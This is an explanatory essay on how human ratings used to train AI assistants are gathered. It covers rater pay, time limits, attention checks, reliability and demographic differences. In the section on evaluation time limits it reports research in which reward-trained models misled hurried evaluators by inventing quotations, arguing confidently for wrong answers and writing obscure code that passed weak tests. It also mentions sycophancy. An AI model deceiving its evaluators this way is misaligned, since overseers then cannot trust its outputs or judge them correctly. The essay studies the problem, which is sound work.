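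Even a perfectly remembered outcome is weak evidence of whether one piece of advice was good. Suppose good advice raises the chance that a rent dispute ends well from 50% to 60%. If a developer compares pairs of tenants, one who got the good advice and one who didn't, the first does better in 30% of pairs, worse in 20%, and the same in 50%. When the outcomes differ, the tenant who got the good advice does better only 60% of the time.

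Luck of this kind is mostly random error, so more data can overcome it, but more data can't correct a shared liking for false promises. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% with reasonable certainty still takes about 385 known outcomes for each kind of advice. If one user in 20 answers the follow-up question, the developer has to send it to about 7,700 users for each kind. Those who answer may again be the ones with unusually good or bad news.

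Published plans for using later judgements are still more common than results. In April 2025, OpenAI said it would revise how it uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The changes it listed three days later were mostly better checks before release, such as tests for sycophancy and a trial phase for volunteers. They didn't include a delayed rating. In 2026, Sharma and colleagues recommended training on long-term outcomes, interviewing users and following them across several conversations, but didn't test any of these.

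They also cite two randomised trials from 2025 that followed people through sustained use of AI. Neither found a discernible long-term benefit for psychological or social well-being. Such trials address some of the problems with thumbs data, because the researchers decide who uses the assistant and measure the results later. But they produce an average effect for each group rather than a label for each reply, so they are better suited to checking a finished assistant than to training one.

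Developers could use follow-up questions in a similar way, by randomly assigning users to two versions of an assistant and contacting a random sample a month after they asked for advice. Users would report what they did and what happened, then reread the chat and rate it. If the version with more thumbs-up also had more regretful users, the developer would know not to train on thumbs ratings for that kind of advice, even with too few reported outcomes to train on instead.

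## Pay and time pressure

The tenant rates her chat for free and can close the page whenever she likes. The reader who scores it 2 out of 7 has an employer, who decides how much she earns, whether she is paid by the transcript or by the hour, whether accurate work earns a bonus, and how long she may take. Suppose she earns $1 per transcript. If she takes the five minutes needed to read each one properly, she makes $12 an hour, and if she skims each one in two minutes, she makes $30. Paying $2 per transcript would double both figures, so skimming would still pay two and a half times as much. An hourly wage removes the reward for skimming, unless it comes with a quota.

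### Higher pay

Mason and Watts (2009) ran two experiments on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. Workers who earned more per task did more tasks, but did them no better. They also thought their work was worth more, so the higher rate gave them no extra motivation. The payment scheme made more difference than the rate. A quota scheme, which pays for finishing a set of items, produced better work for less money than an equivalent rate per item. Mao, Kamar and colleagues likewise found in *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* that payment schemes with similar costs led to different levels of accuracy and time spent.

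*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) found that higher pay could improve quality. The researchers asked 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers to proofread an article containing 20 planted typos for a base payment of $0.50. Workers who learned they would also get an unconditional $1 found 1.3 more typos on average than those who got only the base payment.

The researchers attribute this to fear of rejection. On Mechanical Turk, the person who posts a task can refuse the finished work, and the worker then loses the payment and some of her reputation on the site. When Ho and colleagues guaranteed the base payment to anyone who found a single typo, workers without a bonus found 1.5 fewer. In their model, a worker chooses the quality q that gives her the highest expected gain:

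U(q) = p × Pr(base | q) + b × Pr(bonus | q) − c(q)

Here p is the base payment, b is the bonus, c is the cost of her effort, and the probabilities are her own guesses. Suppose careful work costs her $0.25 more in effort than skimming and raises her chance of acceptance from 80% to 100%. At a base payment of $0.50, careful work raises her expected payment by only $0.10, so she skims. At $1.50, it raises her expected payment by $0.30, so she reads carefully. If her work is certain to be accepted either way, a higher base payment gives her no reason to read more carefully.

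This may explain the conflict with Mason and Watts. Ho and colleagues suggest that workers in earlier studies had either easy tasks or instructions that described acceptable work, so they had less reason to worry about rejection.

### Bonuses for accuracy

Ho and colleagues offered another group of proofreaders the extra $1 only if they found at least 75% of the typos that other workers had found. This group did about as well as workers who got the $1 unconditionally, but cost $0.97 per worker instead of $1.50. In a follow-up, a 25% threshold worked about as well as 75%, but a 100% threshold produced no significant gain, perhaps because some workers gave up. A five-cent bonus had little or no effect.

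The bonuses helped only on some tasks:

| Task | Relation between time spent and quality | Effect of a $1 accuracy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Finding typos | 0.42 more typos per minute | 1.3 more typos found |
| Spotting differences between pictures | 0.17 more correct answers per minute | Significantly more correct answers |
| Transcribing handwriting | None detected | No significant effect |
| Transcribing accented speech | None detected | No significant effect |

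Workers transcribing handwriting already got 95% of the words right, which left little room for improvement. Those transcribing speech got only 75% right, but trying harder probably didn't help them understand an unfamiliar accent. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend a small pilot at fixed pay. If people who take longer don't do better, an accuracy bonus is unlikely to help.

Reading a conversation involves both kinds of task. A reader who tries harder can notice that the assistant never asked where the tenant lives, but a bonus won't teach her housing law during a shift.

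Better instructions can improve accuracy more than a bonus does. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023) had 307 people label images with clear rules, incomplete rules or a vague standard. Some could earn a £3 accuracy bonus on top of their £4.50 base pay. Clear rules made annotators 14% more accurate than the vague standard, while the bonus made them 3% more accurate. Annotators with both were right about 87% of the time, but took 3.4 seconds per image, 32% longer than the fastest group. Rules improved accuracy at a lower labour cost than the bonus did. Such rules are harder to write for conversations, because few features of a good reply can be ticked off like the contents of a picture.

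Paying a bonus for accuracy also requires a right answer, and a preference between two replies often has none. One alternative is to pay raters for predicting each other's answers. *Designing Incentives Inexpert Human Raters* reports that Mechanical Turk workers were most accurate when their pay depended on anticipating other workers' answers. This approach is useful for factual questions but risky for preferences. If 60% of careful raters prefer reply A, a reward model trained on their honest labels learns a modest reward gap of 0.41 between the replies. If the raters' pay depends on matching the majority, they may all choose A, and the model will learn that almost no one prefers B.

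### Confident answers

Hurried raters may save effort by relying on whatever is quickest to judge, such as how sure an answer sounds, and then their errors all favour the same kind of reply. This could do more damage than random guessing, which weakens a preference without reversing it.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this with the language models of the time. They instructed the models to answer authoritatively or cautiously, and in simple or complex language. One group of crowd workers scored the overall quality of each reply and another marked its errors. The researchers themselves also checked 300 examples for each type of error to estimate the true error rates.

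The crowd workers missed factual errors, and missed more of them when the reply was assertive. They thought the cautious replies contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. Overall quality scores correlated at 0.68 with how assertive a reply seemed. Better answers may also sound more confident, so this correlation alone doesn't show that people reward confidence, but the comparison with the researchers' checks suggests a bias.

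In a separate experiment with 900 outputs, refusing to answer lowered a reply's overall score the most, and factual errors lowered it much less. A factual error takes more work to find than a refusal. Hosking and colleagues didn't vary pay or time, so we can't tell from their results how much of the problem came from haste. Their workers were at least somewhat attentive, because when the researchers inserted a reply to a different prompt, workers scored it below the other reply more than 97% of the time.

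### Three minutes for a long passage

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), evaluators had time limits. Thirty-five people recruited through the freelancing site Upwork had three minutes per question to judge a model's answers about passages of about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words. They could consult the passage, but reading all of it in that time would mean reading more than 1,200 words a minute. Ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it with their own tests.

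Each group judged outputs from before and after the model was trained to earn reward. For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one made for this task and one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers. A false positive here is a wrong output the evaluator accepted as correct.

| Task and reward | Time limit | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
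|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 3 minutes | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 3 minutes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 10 minutes | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. The trained models invented supporting quotations, argued more consistently for wrong answers, and wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' few simple tests.

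The evaluators used the full three minutes on questions, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's. They also had a bonus for accuracy, earning $3 for a correct judgement of an answer and $1.50 for a wrong one, but the rules did not let them take more time to earn it.

The bonus for judging programs may also have distorted the confidence scores. A completely confident judgement paid $9 if correct and $1 if wrong, while admitting uncertainty paid $2. An evaluator with no idea would therefore earn $5 on average by guessing with complete confidence. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage noncommittal answers, and they warn against reading these scores as true probabilities.

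The time limits applied only to the people who tested the models, so the results don't show that training on hurried approval made the models misleading. The task-specific reward model had learned from people who were told to do their best without a time limit, and programs were rewarded for passing two simple tests. No evaluators judged the same outputs with unlimited time. The correct answers did come from people who worked without a limit, but they worked in groups of three to five, and the dataset's creators combined their verdicts.

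A later review, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts), found that the training software cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models didn't receive the passages at all. A model trained this way can only learn to sound right, because it has no way to learn which answers are correct. The software also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

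The reviewers repeated the training with the general reward model, using a newer model, Llama 3.1, and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, while in the original setup it stayed at about 50%. With the newer model and cut passages, accuracy hardly improved, but it didn't fall as reward rose. They tested only one of the three cases and didn't repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows how often hurried readers would accept the corrected model's wrong answers.

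According to the review, the original researchers defend the limited information as realistic because human evaluators also lack the time to check everything. That fairly describes some rating jobs, but the paper presented its setup as standard practice. Its result now seems to show the risk of rewarding answers that the judge can't check, rather than the effect of ordinary training. A more modest finding still holds, which is that even before the reward training, people who had three minutes and access to the passage misjudged about two answers in five.

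### Raters' own accounts

Commercial rating work can have similar limits. Bloomberg interviewed contractors who rated answers from Google's chatbot, then called Bard. The report, as quoted by OSnews, describes complicated instructions and deadlines as short as three minutes, for subjects ranging from medication doses to state laws. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* reports that their pay started at $14 an hour.

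Later accounts concern GlobalLogic, which employs raters for Google's current assistant, Gemini. The Nation (2025) cites a union organiser's estimate that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers through seven to ten contractors. GlobalLogic had about 1,400 raters and laid off hundreds of workers in early 2025. The Nation reports that raters hired through staffing agencies earned about two thirds of their colleagues' wages. Consistent with this, Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise* gives hourly pay of $28 to $32 for the original "super raters" and $18 to $22 for those hired later through other firms.

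Some raters also say they risk their jobs by complaining. One of them, a team leader named Levario, circulated a union survey about pay and conditions. GlobalLogic then introduced a policy on "social spaces", and Fortune (2025) describes a complaint alleging that workers were illegally silenced. If raters are afraid to report that a deadline is too short, the developer may never learn which labels were rushed.

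These accounts come from workers, some of them in a dispute with their employer. They are good evidence of the conditions but don't measure any effect on the labels, because none includes a comparison of scores between raters paid $20 an hour and those paid $30, or between raters given three minutes and those given ten. Based on the experiments on pay, the deadline is probably the greater threat to accuracy, though low wages may also drive experienced raters away.

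### Filters and the people they exclude

Developers can't directly observe how carefully raters think, so they infer carelessness from what they can measure, most simply speed. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) dropped annotators who failed spot checks or clicked through the pages quickly. It aimed to pay $16 an hour and priced each batch accordingly. A batch of seven quick judgements paid $0.50, which at that rate allows about 16 seconds per judgement. A batch of five that also involved checking citations paid $2.55, which allows nearly two minutes each.

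Such averages can make a fast reader look careless and someone who leaves the page open and then guesses look diligent. In the same study's pilot, checking how well citations covered an answer took longer when the model had used its own words instead of quoting. At a fixed price per item, people therefore earn the least per hour on the answers that need the most checking. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) guarded against this by raising the payment when a task took longer than estimated.

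Many projects also admit only people with a good record. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* required an approval rating of at least 95%, and Hosking and colleagues required 100%. On sites such as Mechanical Turk, this rating is the share of a person's submitted work that was accepted. Two rejections lower it to 99.8% for someone who has done 1,000 tasks, but to 90% for a newcomer who has done 20. A rule of 100% excludes both of them, even if the rejections were mistakes. In Svikhnushina and Pu's study, rejection rates reached a quarter. But the proofreading experiment suggests that the threat of rejection makes people work harder, so guaranteeing payment may reduce their effort.

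Attention checks are meant to catch raters who aren't reading at all. A typical one tells the rater to choose a particular answer. Because this looks different from the real task, a rater can learn to spot it and skim everything else. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) instead recommends golden questions, which are items with a known answer mixed in among the normal ones. They should look like the rest of the work, and careful people should nearly always agree on the answer. In the paper's experiments on the recruitment site Prolific, golden questions revealed raters' behaviour better than these instructed checks did.

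Suppose a rater must give the expected answer to at least eight of ten golden questions, and careful raters give it 95% of the time:

| Rater | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| Reads every item carefully | 99% |
| Reads half and guesses the rest | 45% |
| Guesses throughout | 5% |

The test catches raters who guess throughout but passes nearly half of those who do half the work. Adding questions improves it only slowly, because raters adjust their effort to the test. In Liu, Cai and colleagues' analysis, the developer's loss from not seeing how hard raters work shrinks in proportion to 1 / √(n log n), where n is the number of golden questions. Going from 25 questions to 100 cuts that loss by a little more than half.

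The need for questions with certain answers also limits what the test can cover. If only 60% of careful raters gave the expected answer to each question, a careful rater would fail the test 83% of the time, and many of those who failed would simply hold an honest minority preference. With easy questions, the developer learns who is paying attention but not who would notice a confidently stated mistake. Workers in Hosking and colleagues' study did very well on the misplaced replies but still missed factual errors.

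*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking whether raters are consistent with themselves instead of using an answer key, because comparing them with an expert works poorly when people have different preferences. A rater with unusual but steady preferences would pass this check, but so would one who always picks the longer reply.

### Raters who use AI

Raters can also use a chatbot to do the work. IBTimes Australia has reported that OpenAI contractors lost their jobs for using AI on ChatGPT training work. The report does not show how common this is.

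The temptation is strongest when raters are paid per item or have a quota. At Banerjee and colleagues' prices, a developer would pay roughly a hundred times what an AI judge's label costs, while believing it had an independent human check on its AI labels.

The usual filters may do little to stop raters from submitting a chatbot's answers. An AI model can pass golden questions that nearly everyone finds easy, and AI judges can be so consistent that a self-consistency check might rank them above honest people. A speed filter catches only raters who submit the chatbot's answer immediately. Accuracy bonuses could encourage cheating if the chatbot is better at the golden questions than a tired rater. Asking for written reasons helps less than it once did, because a chatbot can write those too.

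### Taps and quotas

Users can be just as hasty as paid readers. Wen and colleagues describe much crowdsourced feedback as coming from anonymous users who spend perhaps a minute on it. But a user in a hurry can leave without rating anything, and most do. A paid reader has to score every transcript, so she tends to guess on the ones she had no time to finish.

Time pressure also affects retrospective judgements more when the conversation is long. When the tenant taps thumbs-up, she has just read the reply because she wanted the answer, however long it was. She may have skipped the details, but she knows what she asked for. A reader with a quota of 12 transcripts an hour has five minutes for each. At 250 words a minute, she can read 1,250 words in that time, which is enough for a short chat but less than half of a 3,000-word one. If she reads from the top and scores when the time runs out,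 the letter that the assistant drafted near the end may not affect her score.

A developer can do more about the reader's haste than about the tenant's. It can set her time limit according to the transcript's length, pay her by the hour without a quota, and let her answer "not enough time to judge" without lowering her pay or approval rating. Those answers would also show which conversations need longer deadlines.

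## Who the raters are and how many are needed

A careful reader with plenty of time still gives only one person's view of a conversation. Another reader might score the tenant's chat 4 instead of 2 because he is more lenient, noticed something different, or values warmth more than legal detail. A developer has to decide how many readers each conversation needs and who they should be.

### How many readers a score needs

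For *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) recruited 124 crowd workers to read 200 dialogues in which one person recommended films to another. The workers took the viewpoint of the person looking for a film and rated 18 qualities on a five-point scale, from accuracy to how human the recommender seemed. The researchers removed seven for careless work, which left about five sets of ratings per dialogue.

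Their main statistical model splits each rating into parts:

rating = overall average + quality of the dialogue + severity of the rater + leftover noise

The reliability of a single rating is the share of the total variation that comes from the dialogues. If D, S and N are the variances of dialogue quality, severity and noise, that share is D / (D + S + N). Averaging the scores of k raters divides the severity and noise by k:

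reliability of the average = D / (D + (S + N) / k)

A single rating of satisfaction had a reliability of 0.30, so if the total variation is 1, D is 0.30 and S + N is 0.70. The formula gives a reliability of 0.69 with about five raters and 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70/7) = 0.75 with seven. The researchers count 0.75 as the threshold for good reliability. The last column below shows the results of the same formula for other qualities.

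| Quality | One rating | About five averaged | Raters needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 0.30 | 0.69 | 7 |
| Usefulness | 0.28 | 0.67 | 8 |
| Explainability | 0.19 | 0.55 | 13 |
| Rapport | 0.15 | 0.47 | 17 |
| Humanness | 0.12 | 0.41 | 22 |

Müller and colleagues also tried a simpler model with no term for severity, which estimated the reliability of 17 of the 18 qualities as zero. This can happen if, for example, a strict reader gives dialogues A and B scores of 2 and 3, while a lenient reader gives them 4 and 5. Both readers rate B one point higher, but a model without severity treats the two-point difference between the readers on each dialogue as noise. Noise that large could easily produce a one-point gap between the dialogues, so the estimated reliability is below zero, which researchers usually report as zero.

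Severity probably doesn't fully explain the zeros in this study. In the example, the same two readers scored both dialogues, but Müller and colleagues gave each worker a random nine of the 200. That should have spread strict and lenient workers fairly evenly, so the two models should have given similar results. Krippendorff's alpha doesn't correct for severity either, yet it was 0.28 for satisfaction. The exact zeros may come partly from how the software fitted the simpler model.

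Severity does the most harm when different people score the conversations a developer wants to compare. If only the lenient reader scored A and only the strict one scored B, A would get a 4 and B a 3, although both readers prefer B. If the same readers score both conversations, their severity cancels out. For example, if severity made up 0.30 of the 0.70 in the satisfaction ratings, four readers who each scored every dialogue could compare them as reliably as seven readers chosen at random for each dialogue.

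The right number of raters also depends on what the labels are for. A test set needs a reliable score for each conversation. For training, a developer who can afford 2,200 ratings may do better with one rating for each of 2,200 conversations than with 22 for each of 100, because a reward model can average out random errors across similar conversations.

### One impression behind many scores

The 18 qualities overlapped a great deal. Satisfaction, trust and the intention to use the system rose and fell together, as did accuracy, usefulness, ease of use and how well the recommender seemed to understand the request. Müller and colleagues interpret this as a strong halo effect.

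Real differences between the dialogues could also produce part of this pattern. A recommender who understands the request will usually suggest more suitable films, so accuracy and understanding should be related even if workers judge them separately. To isolate the halo effect, researchers would need dialogues in which the recommender does well in one respect and badly in another, such as being charming but suggesting the wrong films.

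Five qualities, including humanness and rapport, were distinct from the others, and the researchers suggest keeping such social qualities as separate measures. But ratings of these five were also among the least reliable, which may partly explain the separation. Average scores for satisfaction (reliability 0.69) and humanness (0.41) would correlate at only about 0.53 even if both measured the same impression.

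More raters would reduce the noise but not the halo effect. If every reader adds half a point to the accuracy score when a recommender is friendly, the average will be half a point too high with five readers or fifty. Asking different readers about different qualities, as Siro and colleagues did, stops one person's general impression from influencing all the scores, but it doesn't help if friendliness sways every reader.

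The study can't show whether the workers' ratings were valid, because it had no ratings from the dialogue participants. The participants were also talking to each other rather than to an AI system, where a question about humanness would make more sense.

### Do different groups give different labels?

If raters differ only by chance or in how harshly they score, it doesn't much matter who they are. Several large datasets record raters' backgrounds to test whether it does matter.

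In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected safety ratings of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into giving harmful replies. For one part of the dataset, they recruited 123 people in the United States, aiming for equal numbers in each combination of age group and race or ethnicity. Each person rated the chatbot's last reply in all 350 conversations by answering 16 questions about problems such as harmful content, bias and misinformation. If a rater answered yes to any question, the researchers recorded that rater's judgement of the conversation as unsafe. After removing 19 raters for poor work, they had 104 judgements of each conversation.

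*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes one conversation in which the user proposes looking for a lynching tree and the chatbot cheerfully promises to wait. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. Chance could produce a gap this large in about one conversation in 50, so a dataset of 350 might contain several such gaps. But the history of lynching gives Black Americans an obvious reason to react more strongly, so chance is a less likely explanation here.

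Homan and colleagues found no clear effect of race or gender alone on safety ratings across 1,340 conversations and 252 raters, but found stronger effects for some combinations of the two. They estimated that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters to do so. Indigenous raters responded most to how harmful experts thought a conversation was. Their estimated chance of calling it unsafe rose from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, while White raters' chance differed by only 11 percentage points. But the dataset had only ten Indigenous raters, so a few unusual people could have produced much of this difference.

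The raters in both papers were outsiders reading finished conversations. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, instead asked 1,500 people born in 75 countries to rate models' answers during their own conversations. In late 2023, participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Up to four models answered each opening message, the participant rated every answer on a slider, and the highest-rated model continued the conversation.

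The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa. But participants chose their own topics, and the ranking changed with the topic too, so these differences can't show how people from different places would rate the same answers. Some of the differences may also be noise. When Kirk and colleagues drew random samples of 100 people, the ten leading models were hard to tell apart.

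*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) offers a better-controlled comparison. Its dataset, POPQUORN, draws on 1,484 annotators matched to the US population by sex, age and race. Among other tasks, 262 of them rated how offensive Reddit comments were, and 506 rated how polite work emails were. The differences below are in points on a five-point scale, after adjusting for the item and the annotator's other characteristics.

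| Groups compared | Offensiveness | Politeness |
|---|---|---|
| Black and Asian | +0.18 | +0.19 |
| White and Asian | −0.10 | +0.06 |
| Women and men | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.04 |
| Aged 60–64 and aged 18–25 | +0.31 | +0.25 |
| Graduate degree and high school | +0.05 (not significant) | −0.14 |

A positive number means the group named first gave higher ratings, so the average Black annotator rated the same comment 0.29 points more offensive than the average White annotator did.

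### How much a person's group predicts

The POPQUORN differences are less certain than they look. Each annotator rated 50 comments, but the analysis did not account for how severe each annotator was, so it treated 50 ratings from one strict person as if they came from 50 people. If stable differences between annotators made up a fifth of the variation left after allowing for the comment, the true margins of error would be about 3.3 times the published ones. The difference of 0.18 between Black and Asian annotators would then no longer be statistically significant.

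*Who and What?*, a 2026 reanalysis of POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings and other datasets of harmful language, added the missing term. With it included, no annotator characteristic had a clear effect by itself in POPQUORN or in a dataset of hate speech ratings. Most of the clear effects came from the wording of the comments. The method pushes small, uncertain effects towards zero, so these results don't prove that the groups rated alike.

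POPQUORN found two clear cases in which the effect of a comment's wording depended on the annotator: hateful words influenced older annotators' ratings more than younger ones', and men and women responded differently to comments that named people. Such group differences appear only for some texts, so comparing average ratings could easily miss them.

In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variation in whether annotators labelled them sexist, leaving 8% for demographics and everything else. Yet Black annotators' odds of labelling a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those of White annotators. At that ratio, if half of White annotators label a borderline tweet sexist, 85% of Black annotators would too. For a tweet that only 1% of White annotators label sexist, the share of Black annotators would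 be 5%. A large difference between groups on borderline tweets explains little of the total variation when most tweets are clear cases.

A similar calculation applies to ratings on a scale. If two equally large groups differ by 0.29 points on average, and people typically differ from their own group's average by a whole point, group membership explains about 2% of the variation and is a poor predictor of any one person's rating. But if a comment averages 2.9 in one group and 3.2 in the other, a filter with a cut-off at 3 would remove it using one group's ratings and keep it using the other's.

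Information about the individual rater usually predicts ratings better than demographics do. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) trained language models to predict particular people's ratings of texts. The models generally did better when given the annotator's identity than when given only the person's demographics, though even the best were far from perfect. In Homan and colleagues' analysis, a model with a term for each rater and each conversation accounted for 58.8% of the variation in safety ratings. Adding demographics and the round of data collection raised this only to 60.4%. Groups could still differ considerably despite this small increase, because the term for each rater already includes any stable difference that comes from the rater's background.

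### How a majority vote erases a minority

The lynching conversation shows how recruitment can decide a label. In the balanced DICES sample, 61 of 104 raters called it unsafe. Suppose a developer instead recruits a panel that is 80% White and 20% Black, and both groups judge the conversation as they did in DICES. The expected share who call it unsafe is

0.80 × 0.36 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.43

Most of the panel would then not call the conversation unsafe, although most of its Black members would. A panel of five would still have an "unsafe" majority 37% of the time by chance, compared with 7% for a panel of 101. A larger panel makes the label more reliable, but it also makes the minority's judgement less likely to affect the label. If this happened with every conversation of this kind, the training data would contain almost no sign that anyone had objected.

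Keeping every individual label preserves the 43%, but not the fact that Black raters objected much more often than White ones. To see that difference, the developer would need to record who gave each label. The developer would then have to decide how much weight to give each group's view, which statistics can't determine.

Kirk and colleagues found a similar conflict when they simulated choosing one model for everybody in their US sample. Models chosen by 100 White participants suited the whole sample better, on average, than models chosen by 100 representative participants, but suited non-White participants less well. Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a US participant's favourite among four.

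### Specialists and the crowd

A balanced crowd can still miss things a specialist would notice. In DICES, one of Google's in-house safety experts also labelled each of the 350 conversations, and a pool of five experts checked the label. The crowd's majority disagreed with the expert label on 34% of conversations. The experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe on 30% of all conversations, and the reverse happened on 4%.

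This imbalance suggests that the two groups had different standards or knowledge, since random mistakes alone would be unlikely to produce such a one-sided result. The experts write the guidelines for Google's raters, so they may have recognised policy violations that meant little to other people. Their judgement is the better guide if the label is meant to measure compliance with the policy. But if it is meant to measure whether the public would find a reply harmful, the experts' agreement with one another could simply reflect shared training.

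A majority vote may also be the wrong way to use crowd ratings, because a third of raters might notice a danger that the others overlooked. A developer could have a specialist review any conversation that at least a third of the crowd calls unsafe. This would cost less than having specialists read everything and would catch some cases that a majority vote would miss.

Specialists may also judge a user's experience better than language models do, as the experts in the coaching study usually did. But both the experts and the models had to work from the transcript, without knowing how each user tended to rate things.

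### Predicting one user's satisfaction

In *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave a language-model judge this kind of information. They used conversations in which Chinese-speaking participants worked with an AI assistant to plan recipes, gifts, trips or how to learn a skill. Participants rated every reply from 1 to 5, but only after each conversation had ended, so these turn-level ratings are retrospective.

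Before judging replies about travel, for example, the judge summarised the same user's ratings on the other kinds of task. The summary included her average score, what usually separated her 3s from her 4s, and what separated her 4s from her 5s. The judge then scored the replies and adjusted its scores to match the spread of her earlier ratings. The researchers tested it on 6,474 replies to 90 users and measured agreement using a version of kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones.

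| How the system predicted the user's score | Weighted kappa | F1 for finding dissatisfied turns |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with a general rubric | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Copying the user's score for a similar earlier turn | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Judge with a summary of the user's past ratings | 0.36 | 0.37 |

The general-rubric judge in the table had the highest kappa of the judges given no information about the user. Another of these judges was better at finding dissatisfied turns (0.30), but worse than the personalised one. In a smaller test with 20 users, stronger language models raised the personalised judge's kappa from 0.34 to as much as 0.42.

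These results support modelling individuals, but some of the gain may come from learning how harshly each user scores. Copying an old score already did better than a general judge. A system that has learned only that one user rarely gives a 5 will predict her scores more accurately, but it can't predict which of two replies she would prefer. A more useful test for preference pairs would check whether the judge ranks replies to the same user as that user did.

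Wang and colleagues then used the judge to compare newer assistants without asking users to rate their replies. They describe this as a way to screen models before testing them with people. Even a perfect prediction of satisfaction would be limited as a training label, because it would reproduce users' mistakes. It would have predicted the tenant's thumbs-up for the careless advice about rent.

### When disagreement is an error

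The leftover noise in Müller and colleagues' model can include both carelessness and differences in taste. If a worker scores a dialogue two points below what the model predicts from her severity, she may have misread it, or she may dislike long recommendations. One rating isn't enough to tell which, but having her rate the dialogue again some weeks later could help.

Whether the question has a correct answer also matters. In another POPQUORN task, annotators answered questions about short passages, and people with graduate degrees did somewhat better than people with only a high school education. A group difference in this task is more likely to reflect reading skill than an equally valid point of view. But answer keys can be wrong. When Pei and Jurgens checked 50 answers that the official key had marked down, they found that eight were correct.

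Developers who treat disagreement as error may remove the people whose views they most need. Homan and colleagues checked raters who disagreed with others unusually often, repeatedly gave the same answer, or worked at an unusual speed, and looked at each person's answers before excluding anyone. In the balanced part of DICES, they excluded Black and White raters at similar rates (6 of 29 and 5 of 30) but men more often than women (14 of 61 and 5 of 62). Developers can compare exclusions across groups in the same way before discarding any labels.

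Asking raters for a short reason can help distinguish mistakes from useful disagreement in some of the remaining cases. Suppose two readers give the tenant's chat a 2 and a third gives it a 6. If the third reader writes that tenants are allowed to withhold rent anywhere, the developer should ask someone who knows housing law to check the label. If he writes that the tenant was frightened and needed a calm reply first, his score adds information about tone that averaging the scores to 3.3 would hide.
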